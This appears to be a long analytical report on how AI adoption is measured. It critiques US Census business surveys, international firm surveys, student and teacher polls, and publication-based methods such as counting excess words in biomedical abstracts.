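*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the start and end of the old series. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page of Census data tabulated by the consultant Kent Applied, gives the national figures since the change.

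| Two weeks ending | % of US employers using AI | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 3.7 | Producing goods or services |
| Late 2025 | about 10 | Producing goods or services |
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3 | Any business function |
| 8 February 2026 | 17.5 | Any business function |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5 | Any business function |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8 | Any business function |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6 | Any business function |
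| 18 October 2026 | 24.2 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" |
| 1 November 2026 | 25.0 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" |

The November 2025 change to the survey question accounts for part of the almost sevenfold rise in reported use over three years. The rate rose by about seven points around the change, mostly because of the new question. Under the old wording, use grew by a factor of about 2.7 in two years. Under the "any business function" wording, it grew by a factor of 1.4 in just under 11 months.

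Multiplying those two figures gives growth of about 3.8 times, which is more believable than sevenfold but still unreliable, because it assumes that use in producing goods and use in other functions grow at the same pace. Growth rates before and after the change in wording don't compare well either. Allen reports that use under the old wording grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025. Growth since the change has been slower in percentage terms, at 42%, but faster in percentage points, at 7.3. These figures therefore can't establish whether adoption was slowing down or speeding up.

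A single conversion factor can't correct the series either. Allen found that when the wording changed, measured use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The difference makes sense because a law firm's product is largely text, so a lawyer who drafted with AI already counted under the old question, while a factory that used AI in its marketing department didn't. Bick and colleagues ran both versions of their questionnaire in the same month, but the Census Bureau's two series don't overlap. Some real growth may have taken place during the gap that the 2025 federal government shutdown left between them.

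The new wording also changed the picture by firm size. Under the old question, the smallest and the largest firms had the highest rates, and most groups were close together. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted averages of six consecutive surveys and found that firms with 250 or more employees were at about 12% in September 2025, after a slight dip that summer. They were at about 30% by February 2026 under the new question and at 40.7% by early October. The October rates for smaller firms were:

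- 33.5% for firms with 100–249 employees
- 27.9% for 50–99
- 23.8% for 20–49
- 22.1% for 10–19
- 21.1% for 5–9
- 23.3% for 1–4.

About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the national rate mostly reflects use among these very small firms. Use among large firms can change a great deal with little effect on the national rate. A U.S. Census Bureau analysis found that use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The national rate rose by only about two percentage points over the same period.

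Sources may also date the same survey result differently. The U.S. Census Bureau gives a national rate of 19.8% "as of May 3", whereas Kent Applied lists 19.8% under 19 April and 19.5% under 3 May. The figures agree, because the bureau's article uses the last day on which it collected answers and Kent Applied uses the last day of the two weeks that the answers describe.

### A second change of wording

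The last two rows of the table come after another change in the question's wording. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a change that does not affect existing legal definitions. From 19 October, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly called AI.

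The national rate fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, then rose to 25.0%. With about 20,000 replies per survey, a change of less than 0.8 points could be due to chance, and successive surveys go to different panels of firms. The new term has therefore had no clear effect on the rate so far, but two effects may be offsetting each other. Some respondents may not recognise "SI", or may think it means something more advanced than a chatbot, which would lower the rate. The bureau also replaced technical examples, such as machine learning and natural language processing, with ordinary business tasks, such as marketing, coding, pricing and customer service. This may raise the rate by reminding people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

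IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported in December that 13.9% of firms did not know whether they used AI, up from 10–11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. If the roughly three additional percentage points were all users, the rate of use would now be about 28%, so the share of "do not know" answers is worth watching alongside the headline figure.

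Despite its breaks, the BTOS is one of the better tests of whether AI use is lasting, because it measures current use. It also provides independent evidence on the puzzling fall in work use that the RPS recorded between the spring and August of 2026. Over the same months, the share of firms using AI in the BTOS rose from 20.6% at the end of May to 23.2% in late August. Employees might still have used AI less, because a firm counts as a user if even one of its functions uses AI, but the rise makes a general retreat from AI at work less likely.

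### Four other surveys of firms

People often compare these American figures with four others. The first is the headline rate from Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives in four countries. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, published by Britain's Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in October 2026, gives the second. The third comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which restated it in a November report. The fourth is from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, published in August as *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026).

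| Survey | Users, % | Period | Whom the rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives in four countries | 69 | November 2025 – January 2026 | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia whose executives take part in such surveys |
| British government | 32 | January – April 2026 | UK businesses |
| OECD | 20 | 2025 | Firms in OECD countries, generally with at least 10 employees |
| McKinsey | 89 | May – June 2026 | The people who answered, reporting on their organisations |

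All four rates cover AI in general, which seriously limits what they show about generative AI. A bank that gave up chatbots but kept its fraud-detection software would still count as a user. The SBU and the four-country survey are more useful here because both list text generation with large language models as a separate item.

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries with the help of central banks, and found that text generation was the most common use of AI. They asked the same questions in each country, so their study is better suited to comparing countries than a collection of national surveys would be. It does not independently support the Atlanta Fed's 78%, because the Atlanta Fed's team carried out the American part. Large firms are also overrepresented among the American respondents, and the study found that large firms use AI more, so the 69%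 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all firms in the four countries that use AI.

The British survey of businesses is closer in design to the Census Bureau's. Interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI doubled from 16% to 32% in a year. The margin of error on that change is about two points, so chance cannot explain it.

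The rise is still surprisingly large. Technopolis, a consultancy that worked on the 2025 survey, reported that only 5% of businesses planned to adopt AI and that 80% neither used it nor planned to. At least 11% of businesses must therefore have started using AI despite having no plan to a year earlier, unless they had begun to count things as AI that they previously hadn't.

A second official source, Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), makes the new level more credible. It found that the share of businesses with 10 or more employees using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. Among businesses with fewer than 10 employees, the rate was 28%. Most British businesses are that small, so the overall rate must be nearer to 28% than to 35%, and not far from the government's 32%. The rise in the ONS figures was spread over almost three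 years.

During the British fieldwork, the Census Bureau's rate for American firms was between 17% and 20%. Britain may really be ahead, but a firm can more easily count as a user in a telephone interview about AI in general than on a form about the last two weeks. A change to the American question in November 2025 moved the American rate by up to seven points, about half of the gap between the two countries.

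**OECD countries.** The OECD compiles its figures from official surveys in its member countries. *AI adoption matures, but still uneven in OECD firms* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the OECD's November outlook put use at 20% of all firms and 52% of those with 250 or more employees. These figures come from earlier measurements. In January, OECD (2026) had already published rates of 8.7% for 2023, 14.2% for 2024 and 20.2% for 2025. Plotting the November figure as a result for 2026 would wrongly suggest that adoption had levelled off.

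Whether small firms are catching up with large ones also depends on how the gap is measured. According to *SME AI adoption gap widens*, a page from the small-business organisation ICSB, AI use rose from 7% to 17.5% among small firms between 2023 and 2025, and from 30.4% to 52.1% among large firms. The page emphasises that the gap widened, which it did by 11 percentage points. But the relative gap narrowed, as large firms went from being 4.3 times as likely as small ones to use AI to 3 times as likely.

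A separate OECD survey shows how much the way firms are recruited can affect measured AI use. It collected 2,018 responses through online platforms in 12 countries, and 61% of the small and medium-sized firms that responded used at least one AI application. Inc. Arabia's *OECD report 61 percent of SMEs use AI* compares this with the OECD's official rates of 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. Firms reached through online platforms are already more digital than most, and the OECD does not treat them as fully representative. The same caution applies to payment data, such as the card company Ramp's index, which FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes as covering "all businesses".

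McKinsey's 89% is the highest of these figures and describes the narrowest group. It is the share of 1,719 respondents who said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function, so a company with three respondents counts three times. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) notes that the respondents came from 97 countries, that McKinsey weighted their answers by each country's share of world output, and that 36% worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The weighting gives more influence to answers from large economies but does not correct for the excess of large companies within each country. The result may be a fair guide to big, internationally connected organisations, but it is weak evidence about a typical firm.

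McKinsey has changed its survey definition of AI use three times. In 2017, an organisation had to use AI in a core part of its business or at scale. In 2018 and 2019, it only had to have built AI into a process or product. From 2020, it had to have adopted AI in at least one function, and since 2025 it has had to use AI regularly in at least one. The rate fell from 58% in 2019 to 50% in 2020, but because the definition changed that year, the fall does not show that organisations gave AI up. The figures for 2025 and 2026 share a definition and are almost the same, at 88% and 89%. The rate now has little room to rise, and it would fall slowly because an organisation is counted until its last function stops using AI regularly.

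## Measuring use by students and teachers

Students report even higher rates of use than the organisations in McKinsey's survey. In December 2025, the polling company Savanta surveyed 1,054 full-time British undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, and 94% said they had used generative AI to help with assessed work. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) concludes that almost all students now do so. HEPI has commissioned three of these surveys, so they also show how use has changed over time.

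### British undergraduates

The pollsters give students a list of ways to use generative AI when preparing assessed work and ask which they have "ever done". Anyone who ticks at least one counts towards the headline rate.

| % of undergraduates | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use for assessed work | 53 | 89 | 94 |
| Asked AI to explain concepts | 36 | 58 | 61 |
| Included AI text after editing it | 13 | 25 | 25 |
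| Included AI text directly | 3 | 8 | 12 |

(HEPI originally gave the 2025 headline rate as 88%, and many articles still quote that figure.)

Part of the 36-point jump between 2024 and 2025 may come from changes in method. The university admissions service UCAS ran the first poll, and Savanta ran the next two. HEPI has also added answer options each year, which can only raise the share of students who tick at least one. Added options don't inflate the figures for individual uses, and the share of students asking for explanations still rose by 22 points in the same year. Much of the growth was therefore probably real, unless UCAS and Savanta reached very different students.

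The same pollster ran the 2025 and 2026 surveys. If the 2025 sample was about as large as the 2026 one, the three-point rise in using AI to explain concepts may be noise, because the margin of error on that change is about four points. The four-point rise in pasting AI text straight into submitted work is probably real, because its margin is under three points. The share of students who report pasting has quadrupled in two years, although seven in eight still say they have never done it. Some of the increase could come from students being more willing to admit it, because the share who consider pasting acceptable also rose, from 3% to 6% and then 15%.

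The 94% figure is a poor guide to whether use will last, because it counts past users as well as current ones. It can also rise by only six more points, so further growth would hardly show.

A near-100% figure for overall AI use can hide a fall in particular uses. Another question in the same survey covers students' use of AI for any purpose in the current academic year, with options as broad as Google Translate and automatic captions. The share selecting at least one option rose from 92% to 95% between 2025 and 2026, but the share using tools such as ChatGPT to generate text fell from 64% to 56%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Stephenson and Armstrong cannot explain the fall, but suggest that students may be moving to more specialised tools. Figures for specific uses, such as text generation, are better for tracking whether AI use is permanent because they have room to move in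 both directions.

### Why American campuses report such different rates

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education*, surveyed students at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont, between December 2024 and February 2025. They found that 82.7% had used generative AI during the semester. Only 9.4% reported starting before spring 2023, so adoption passed 80% within two years of ChatGPT's release. Another 6% had used AI for their studies in an earlier semester but not in the current one, which means about 7% of the students who had ever used it had stopped.

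Use looks much lower at St. Olaf College, a liberal arts school in Minnesota. In the college's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026), 28% of students had not used a generative AI tool that school year, 59% had used one sometimes or rarely, and 13% often or very often. The college describes the 28% as students who "have never used AI", but the question covered only that school year, so some of them may have used it before.

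A third survey seems to point the other way. Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher questioned 329 students at an unnamed American university in spring 2026, and a table of the answers, published by the blogger levon003 in *Research paper*, shows 84% using generative AI at least once a week. For comparison, *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (Broadbent, 2026) cites a survey of the class of 2025 at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which 73% of seniors used generative AI to support their coursework.

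| Survey | When | What the rate counts | % | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPI, UK | December 2025 | Ever used for assessed work | 94 | 1,054 |
| Middlebury | Winter 2024–25 | Used during the semester | 83 | 634 |
| St. Olaf | 2026 | Used during the school year | 72 | 529 |
| Unnamed US campus | Spring 2026 | Used at least weekly | 84 | 329 |
| UCLA seniors | 2025 | Used for coursework | 73 | 6,639 |

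The unnamed campus's 84% weekly rate depends heavily on the answers students could choose from. In the published table, the answers go straight from "never" to "once a week", so a student who used a chatbot twice a month had to round up or down. Middlebury's scale included less frequent use, and 37% of students there used AI at least weekly while 46% used it less often. If Middlebury had offered the shorter scale and all its light users had rounded up, its weekly rate would have been 83%, almost the same as the unnamed campus's. St. Olaf's scale has a different problem, because each student decides what "often" means.

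Generative AI use differs enough between subjects that a college's mix of subjects can change its campus-wide rate. On the unnamed campus, 49% of humanities and arts students never used generative AI, compared with 8% of everyone else. At St. Olaf, non-use was 48% in the humanities and 21% in natural sciences and mathematics. At Middlebury, use ranged from 54% among literature students to 87% in the natural sciences. If students in each group used AI at the unnamed campus's rates, a college with 10% of its students in humanities and arts would report about 88% use, and a college with 40% would report about 75%.

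Contractor and Reyes suggest that students in some fields may find AI more useful. The blogger wonders whether humanities students also feel more pressure to avoid it, which could lower their use or their willingness to report it.

Subject mix cannot explain all of the difference between Middlebury and St. Olaf, because St. Olaf's rate is also lower within subjects. In the natural sciences the rate is 79% at St. Olaf and 87% at Middlebury, and in the social sciences it is 74% and 85%. St. Olaf's rates are lower even though its survey took place more than a year later and asked about a longer period. Different habits on the two campuses and differences in who replied are both plausible reasons.

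**Who answers.** Most campus surveys go to every student by email, and students choose whether to reply. The resulting error equals the share who did not reply multiplied by the difference in use between those who did and those who didn't. At Middlebury, 634 of 2,760 students, or 23%, reached the AI questions. If use among the rest was 20 points lower, the true rate would be about 67%, some 15 points below the published one. At UCLA, where 71% of seniors replied, the same 20-point difference would lower the rate by only six points, also to 67%. Differences in who answered could therefore explain the whole gap between the two schools' published rates.

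The 20 points are invented, and some evidence suggests that Middlebury's problem is smaller. A separate poll by the student newspaper reached 37% of students and found that 85% used AI in their classes. But that poll also relied on volunteers, so both surveys could be biased in the same direction. Contractor and Reyes weighted their results by subject, but this cannot remove that kind of bias.

A survey sample can be large and still be unrepresentative. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) collected 862 replies from about 7,600 students at the Colorado School of Mines, an engineering university. It considers the sample representative with 98% confidence because it exceeded the size that a standard formula required. That formula assumes a random sample, but these students had answered an email that offered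 them a chance to win a gift card.

### A course that changed its rules

In *Scaffolding GenAI Use in Ethical Essay Writing*, Shakil, Denny and colleagues (2027) studied a compulsory first-year computing course that permitted AI in some years and expected students to use it in another. They followed the course from 2024 to 2026 and collected 1,894 survey responses. Most of the team work at the University of Auckland, and they released the paper in November 2026, ahead of a conference the following February.

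Each student wrote two essays of 400 to 500 words on ethical issues such as digital addiction. Together, the essays counted for 8% of the final grade. After each essay, the researchers asked, "Did you use any generative AI tool to assist in improving your essay?" They used the same wording in all three years.

In 2024 and 2025, the course let students use AI if they disclosed it. In 2026, students who used AI had to write a complete draft on their own before asking an AI tool to refine it. They were to accept suggestions that made the essay clearer and reject any that changed their argument. They also had to hand in the original draft, a reflection on what had changed and a disclosure form. A missing draft or form meant a mark of zero. Students could still submit an essay written without AI.

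| % who used AI | 2024 (optional) | 2025 (optional) | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First essay | 59 | 64 | 93 |
| Second essay | 69 | 68 | 93 |

About two-thirds of students used AI in each of the first two years, and more than nine in ten did in the third. Shakil and colleagues conclude that policy, not the passage of time, drives adoption.

The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is fairly strong. Use rose by 25 points or more within a year, far more than it had changed before. Among users, the share who used AI for grammar and style rose from 61% to 91%, while the share who used it for brainstorming fell from 47% to 15%, as should happen when students have to write the first draft alone. But the 2026 course also had new essay topics and a new marking scheme, and every student followed the new procedure, so there was no comparison group. Some of the increase might have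 happened anyway as AI use spread.

The claim that time made no difference is weaker. With 200 to 360 replies per essay, the margin of error on the change between 2024 and 2025 is about eight percentage points, so the researchers could have missed a five-point rise in use, which the results for the first essay suggest. The 2024 baseline may also be less reliable than the paper implies. The paper gives a response rate of 85% for that year, but 236 and 212 replies from a class of about 570 would be closer to 40%. If the lower figure is right, differences between students who chose to reply and those who didn't could have distorted the 2024 rate of AI use much more than the later ones.

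Two-thirds was at most the ceiling on voluntary AI use for one kind of essay under one set of rules, and two years are too few to establish a ceiling. A third of the students still wrote their essays unaided when they had permission and free tools, but the third year showed that most of them could use AI well once the course expected it.

Rules can presumably push use down as well. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes asked students how likely they would be to use AI under different policies, and the average likelihood was 39 points lower under an outright ban than with no restrictions. The students were reporting their intentions, and those who expect to obey a ban may not do so when a deadline approaches. Even so, these results suggest that a university's rules can change measured use as much as several years of gradual adoption would.

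In Britain too, part of the rise to 94% may come from lecturers' decisions rather than students' own choices. Stephenson and Armstrong note that many students are now encouraged or told to use AI in assessments, and 65% of students say assessment has changed significantly because of AI.

The best test would be to make AI optional again in the same course and repeat the question. A return to about two-thirds would suggest that the rule had kept use high. If use stayed near 90%, either the habit had continued without the rule or AI use had become more common in general. The existing data also cannot show whether anyone kept using AI after the course, because each year's students were different. Only 41% of users in 2024 and 30% in 2025 said they intended to use it again, compared with 49% in 2026.

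Results from one course are also weak evidence about other courses. Computing students probably use AI more readily than literature students, and students may be less tempted to use it for a short essay worth 4% of a grade than for a dissertation.

### Schoolteachers and lecturers

American schoolteachers took up AI quickly in 2024–25 and then levelled off. The longest recent series comes from the research centre of the newspaper Education Week. *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why* (Langreo, 2026) gives the share of teachers who used AI at least a little as 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that use had held steady over the past year.

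Two other survey series give broadly similar results. RAND, an American research organisation, surveys a standing panel of teachers. Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025) reports that RAND found 53% of English, maths and science teachers using AI in spring 2025, up more than 25 points in a year. Gallup runs a study with the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects. *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year* (Ash) reported that six in ten teachers used AI for their work in 2024–25. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) put the figure at 59% a year later.

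Steady current use passes the test set out at the start, and a rate near 60% is high enough that a later fall would be visible. But Gallup's rate covers a whole school year, so a decline would show up sooner in weekly use. Weekly use was 32% in 2024–25, or about half of those who used AI at all. CSBA's *Survey highlights how teachers and principals are using AI* quotes RAND figures for the previous year, when only 20% of the teachers who used AI did so weekly to plan lessons. The two questions differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that use became more frequent.

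**Sellers' surveys.** Companies that sell to schools report higher rates and faster growth. The educational publisher HMH surveys about 1,200 educators a year, and its report *The Educator Confidence Report Findings You Might Have Scrolled Past* (2026) puts AI use at 10% in 2023, 67% in 2025 and 80% in 2026. Gallup and Education Week found no increase in the year that HMH's figure rose 13 points. TPT, an online marketplace where teachers buy and sell lesson materials, also reported 80%, according to THE Journal's *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* (2026). Morning Consult's *AI Readiness in U.S. Schools* (2026), a poll commissioned by IBM, found that 84% of educators had experience using AI tools.

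These companies could have got such results honestly. TPT's 80% includes the 22% of respondents who had tried AI only once or twice. Without them, the figure is 58%, almost exactly Gallup's rate. TPT's 11,500 respondents came from around the world, and nearly a fifth were administrators or support staff. IBM's poll also included school leaders and other staff, and having experience of a tool is closer to having ever used it than to using it now. Still, the sponsor chooses the question and the headline, and a seller has an obvious reason to prefer a high figure.

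Surveys by groups without a commercial interest can also report high rates. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) cites a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, in which 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25. For the same school year, Gallup found 60% and RAND 53%. RAND counted only use for lesson planning and teaching, and Gallup only use for work, while the 85% may include teachers who used AI for other purposes. HEPI's survey also has a commercial sponsor, the digital textbook company Kortext, whose product appears as an example in one of the answer options. Savanta did the polling and HEPI published the questions, so readers can check how much the sponsorship might matter.

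Teachers mostly use AI before the lesson. In Gallup's 2024–25 survey, 60% of teachers had used AI for something, but only 37% used it at least monthly to prepare to teach, the most common task. The next most common tasks were making worksheets (33%) and adapting materials for particular students (28%).

Schools also encourage teachers to use AI more for preparing lessons than for one-to-one teaching. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* describes a Gallup survey of 2,069 public-school teachers from a randomly recruited panel, conducted in February and March 2026. Among teachers with some guidance on preparing lessons, 53% said it encouraged AI use. For one-to-one teaching or tutoring, the figure was 35%, and 69% of all teachers had no guidance on that use. If AI use in schools stays confined to preparation, it could remain common among teachers while pupils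 notice little change in lessons.

The Walton Family Foundation reports that 70% of teachers in schools with an AI policy had used AI in the past year, compared with 60% in schools without one. A policy may give cautious teachers confidence, but schools with many AI enthusiasts may also write policies sooner. Auckland's computing course is better evidence on the effect of rules because the same course changed its rules.

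University teachers at first used generative AI less than their students did, but they seem to have closed much of the gap. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites 2023 figures in which nearly half of American college students used generative AI regularly but only 22% of faculty had adopted it. In July 2026, The College Fix's *Nearly 90% of students, 77% of faculty use AI* (2026) reported a gap of about 13 points. The two pairs of figures come from different surveys. The first pair probably understates the original gap, because it compares regular use by students with any adoption by faculty.

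Instructors may not use generative AI much in their teaching. Lyu and colleagues surveyed 178 instructors at one American university in March 2024. Most knew the technology fairly well, but few used it directly for instruction. The finding is now old, and fewer than a fifth of the thousand or so instructors the university invited took part.

### School pupils

Student use of AI was still rising at the end of 2025. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) draws on RAND's American Youth Panel, a nationally representative group of young people. Between May and December 2025, the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% across middle school, high school and college, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). K-12 Dive reports that use rose from 30% to 46% among middle schoolers, who are roughly 11 to 14 years old, and from 49% to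 63% among high schoolers.

eSchool News' *AI use is on the rise but is guidance keeping pace* (2026) reports RAND results showing that students and teachers used AI at nearly the same rate in 2025, with 54% of students and 53% of core-subject teachers using it. Students appear to have moved ahead since then, as teachers' use has stayed near 60% for a year while high schoolers' use rose 14 points in seven months.

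Pupils' use is also better evidence of voluntary demand than the 93% figure from the computing course. Only 9% of middle schoolers and 7% of high schoolers told RAND that their school permitted AI for homework, and about one in three said their school had any rule about it. Official encouragement is therefore not the main reason pupils keep using chatbots. Teachers could still end much of this use by setting less homework, so a fall in use would not necessarily mean that pupils had lost interest.

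### Misconduct and the school calendar

Students have a reason to hide AI use that most office workers lack, because admitting it may mean admitting to cheating. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) surveyed undergraduates at Dartmouth College and across the United States, with 1,003 students in the national sample (Dartmouth, 2026). Students reported far more misuse by their peers than by themselves. Only a minority said they used AI in potentially harmful ways, such as writing essays or solving problem sets, but most said they knew peers who did (Whitford, 2026, *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do*).

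Students' answers about themselves and about their peers could both be true, despite the difference. Suppose that 10% of students have AI write their essays and that each student knows the habits of 20 others, chosen at random. Then 88% of students (1 − 0.9²⁰) would know at least one person who does this. Gossip about notorious cases would widen the gap. The true rate of misuse is probably higher than students admit, but questions about peers cannot show how much higher.

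Researchers can reduce students' fear of disclosing AI use. Ovi and colleagues kept their survey anonymous and offered the option "generating solutions without first solving the problem" instead of using the word "cheating". Students in the computing course had less reason to hide their use, since the course permitted AI every year and they lost nothing by disclosing it. In 2026 the markers recorded 6–8% of essays as written without AI, close to the 7% of students who reported this in the survey. However, the markers had read each student's own account of using AI, so their figure was not a fully independent check.

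Fear of admitting to cheating probably affects some figures more than others. Most pupils in RAND's panel did not regard brainstorming or looking up facts with AI as cheating, so they had little reason to conceal it. At St. Olaf, 89% of students agreed that using AI to complete tests or assignments was dishonest, so some of the 28% who reported no use may have concealed their use. In HEPI's results, the figure for students who admit to pasting in AI text (12%) is much more likely to be too low than the figure for those who ask AI for explanations (61%).

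The time of year when a survey is run can distort its results, even when everyone answers honestly. A question about "this academic year" covers a few weeks if asked in September and about nine months if asked in May. If 10% of the students who have not yet used AI that year start each month, the rate will be 10% after one month, 27% after three and 61% after nine, even if habits are the same every year. HEPI's December rate for text generation covers only the first few months of the academic year, so it isn't comparable with a rate from the summer term.

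Surveys taken at different times of year can also reach different mixes of students. At the Colorado School of Mines, the share of students who had never used a chatbot for academic or professional work fell from 30.8% in May 2023 to 17.9% in September 2024. The first survey coincided with the end of a semester and the second with the start of one, and first-year students made up 28% of the first sample and 38% of the second. Ovi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend repeating such surveys at the same time each year. The drop of 13 points is too large to be chance, and the later survey's timing may even have hidden some of the growth, because many new students had barely begun their courses and had completed fewer assignments than those who answered in May.

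## Reading adoption from publications

Surveys record only what people are willing to say about their use of AI. Publications offer a check on those answers, because an author who never mentions ChatGPT may still leave signs of it in the text. Some bibliometric studies look for these signs to measure use. Others count papers about generative AI, which measures attention instead, since an article urging lecturers to ban chatbots is counted even if its author doesn't use one.

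### Counting papers about generative AI

Ogunleye, Zakariyyah and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Generative AI for Teaching and Learning Practice*, searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for work on generative AI in university teaching. They combined terms such as "generative AI" with words such as "teaching" and "assessment". The search was broad because a paper on generative AI could match by mentioning language models, and one of the terms was "he", short for higher education. It returned 625 records, which two of the researchers checked separately, with a third settling disagreements. They kept the 355 that were peer-reviewed articles and conference papers in English from 2017 to 2023.

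Three of those papers came out in 2018, 38 in 2022 and 273 in 2023. The sevenfold jump from 2022 to 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT.

Research on industry grew in a similar way. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) cites yearly counts from an earlier review of language models in software engineering, which found 7 papers in 2020, 13 in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 273 in 2023. The review covered 395 papers in all, so 46 fall outside these four years. Most of them probably date from early 2024, so plotting them as a full-year total would wrongly suggest a sharp drop in research.

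A newer review of higher education by Dai and colleagues (2026), which Broadbent cites, found more than 2,700 studies. That is over seven times as many as Ogunleye and colleagues kept, but the two teams may have searched differently, so the ratio is not a growth rate. The count is also cumulative, so it cannot fall. One of the review's four themes is adoption and another is ethics, integrity and governance, so the total mixes studies of use with studies of cheating and how to control it.

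*Transforming scholarly landscapes* comes closer to measuring use by examining how fields outside computer science apply 106 influential language models. The list of models stops in February 2024, and the count excludes proprietary models that have no academic paper.

None of these counts is a good guide to whether use will last. Journals take months to publish a paper, so work already under way would keep the counts up for a while after researchers lost interest. Preprints, which researchers post online before peer review, appear sooner, but a database that holds both versions can count the same paper twice. Alenezi reports that more than half of the software-engineering papers first appeared as preprints.

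Publishing as a whole is also growing. In the data that Geng and Trotta (2025) analysed in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, the preprint site arXiv received the fewest papers in February 2018 (10,593) and the most in October 2024 (24,226). A topic with a constant share of those papers would have more than doubled its count between those months. Generative AI may itself be adding to the growth, since Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that researchers who use language models produce manuscripts faster. Dividing a topic's count by the total number of papers in the database corrects for this growth, but not for changes in which keywords are fashionable, as when an author who would once have written "chatbot" now writes "generative AI".

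Publication counts can mislead about adoption because researchers write about things for many reasons besides their success. Scientists kept studying DDT long after the United States banned it. Attention can also fade while use continues. Few people now write papers on whether office workers use email, for example. A drop in papers about generative AI might therefore mean only that it had become ordinary.

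### The excess-word method

Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "crucial". *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) uses this pattern to estimate how many abstracts had been processed with a language model. The study covers 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

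1. For each year, they calculated the share of abstracts that contained a given word. The share in 2024 is the observed frequency, *p*.
2. They extended the word's trend from 2021 and 2022 to 2024. This gives the expected frequency, *q*, the share that would have contained the word without AI. They left out 2023 because AI could already have affected it.
3. They subtracted one from the other. If nothing else made the word more common, at least *p* − *q* of all abstracts went through a language model.

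For "potential", the gap was 5.2 percentage points. Counting a single word misses AI-edited abstracts that don't contain it, so the researchers also counted abstracts with at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rare words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common words gave 13.4. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. The study's first version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gave a lower bound of 11%, using data only up to June 2024.

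The ratio of *p* to *q* gives more striking numbers but is a poor measure of how many authors use AI. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026) reports that "delve" became 1,500% more common. A word that goes from appearing in one abstract per 1,000 to 16 per 1,000 has increased by that much, but the increase amounts to only 1.5% of abstracts.

The kinds of words that became more common are good evidence that AI caused the increase. Earlier surges followed events: "Ebola" reached about ten times its expected frequency in 2015, "zika" reached 40 times in 2017, and most of the words that surged in 2021 were about Covid. In 2024, almost all the words that surged were matters of style rather than subject, and two-thirds of those were verbs. An outbreak or discovery would not lead researchers in every branch of medicine to start using words like "showcasing".

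### A tighter bound, worked through

Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) show in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that the gap between a word's observed and expected frequency underestimates LLM use. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, a gap of 17 percentage points.

Out of 1,000 abstracts, 500 contain "these", where past trends predict 330. The simple method counts the 170 extra abstracts and gives 17%. But authors also used AI on abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway, which this count misses. The extra 170 must come from the 670 abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word. Even if using AI always added "these" to such an abstract, authors must have used it on at least 170 of the 670, or 25%. Assuming that authors were equally likely to use AI on both groups, the same minimum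 of 25% applies to all 1,000 abstracts.

In general, let *a* be the share of texts that AI altered and *m* the share of those texts that contain the word. Then

*p* = (1 − *a*)*q* + *am*, so *a* = (*p* − *q*)/(*m* − *q*).

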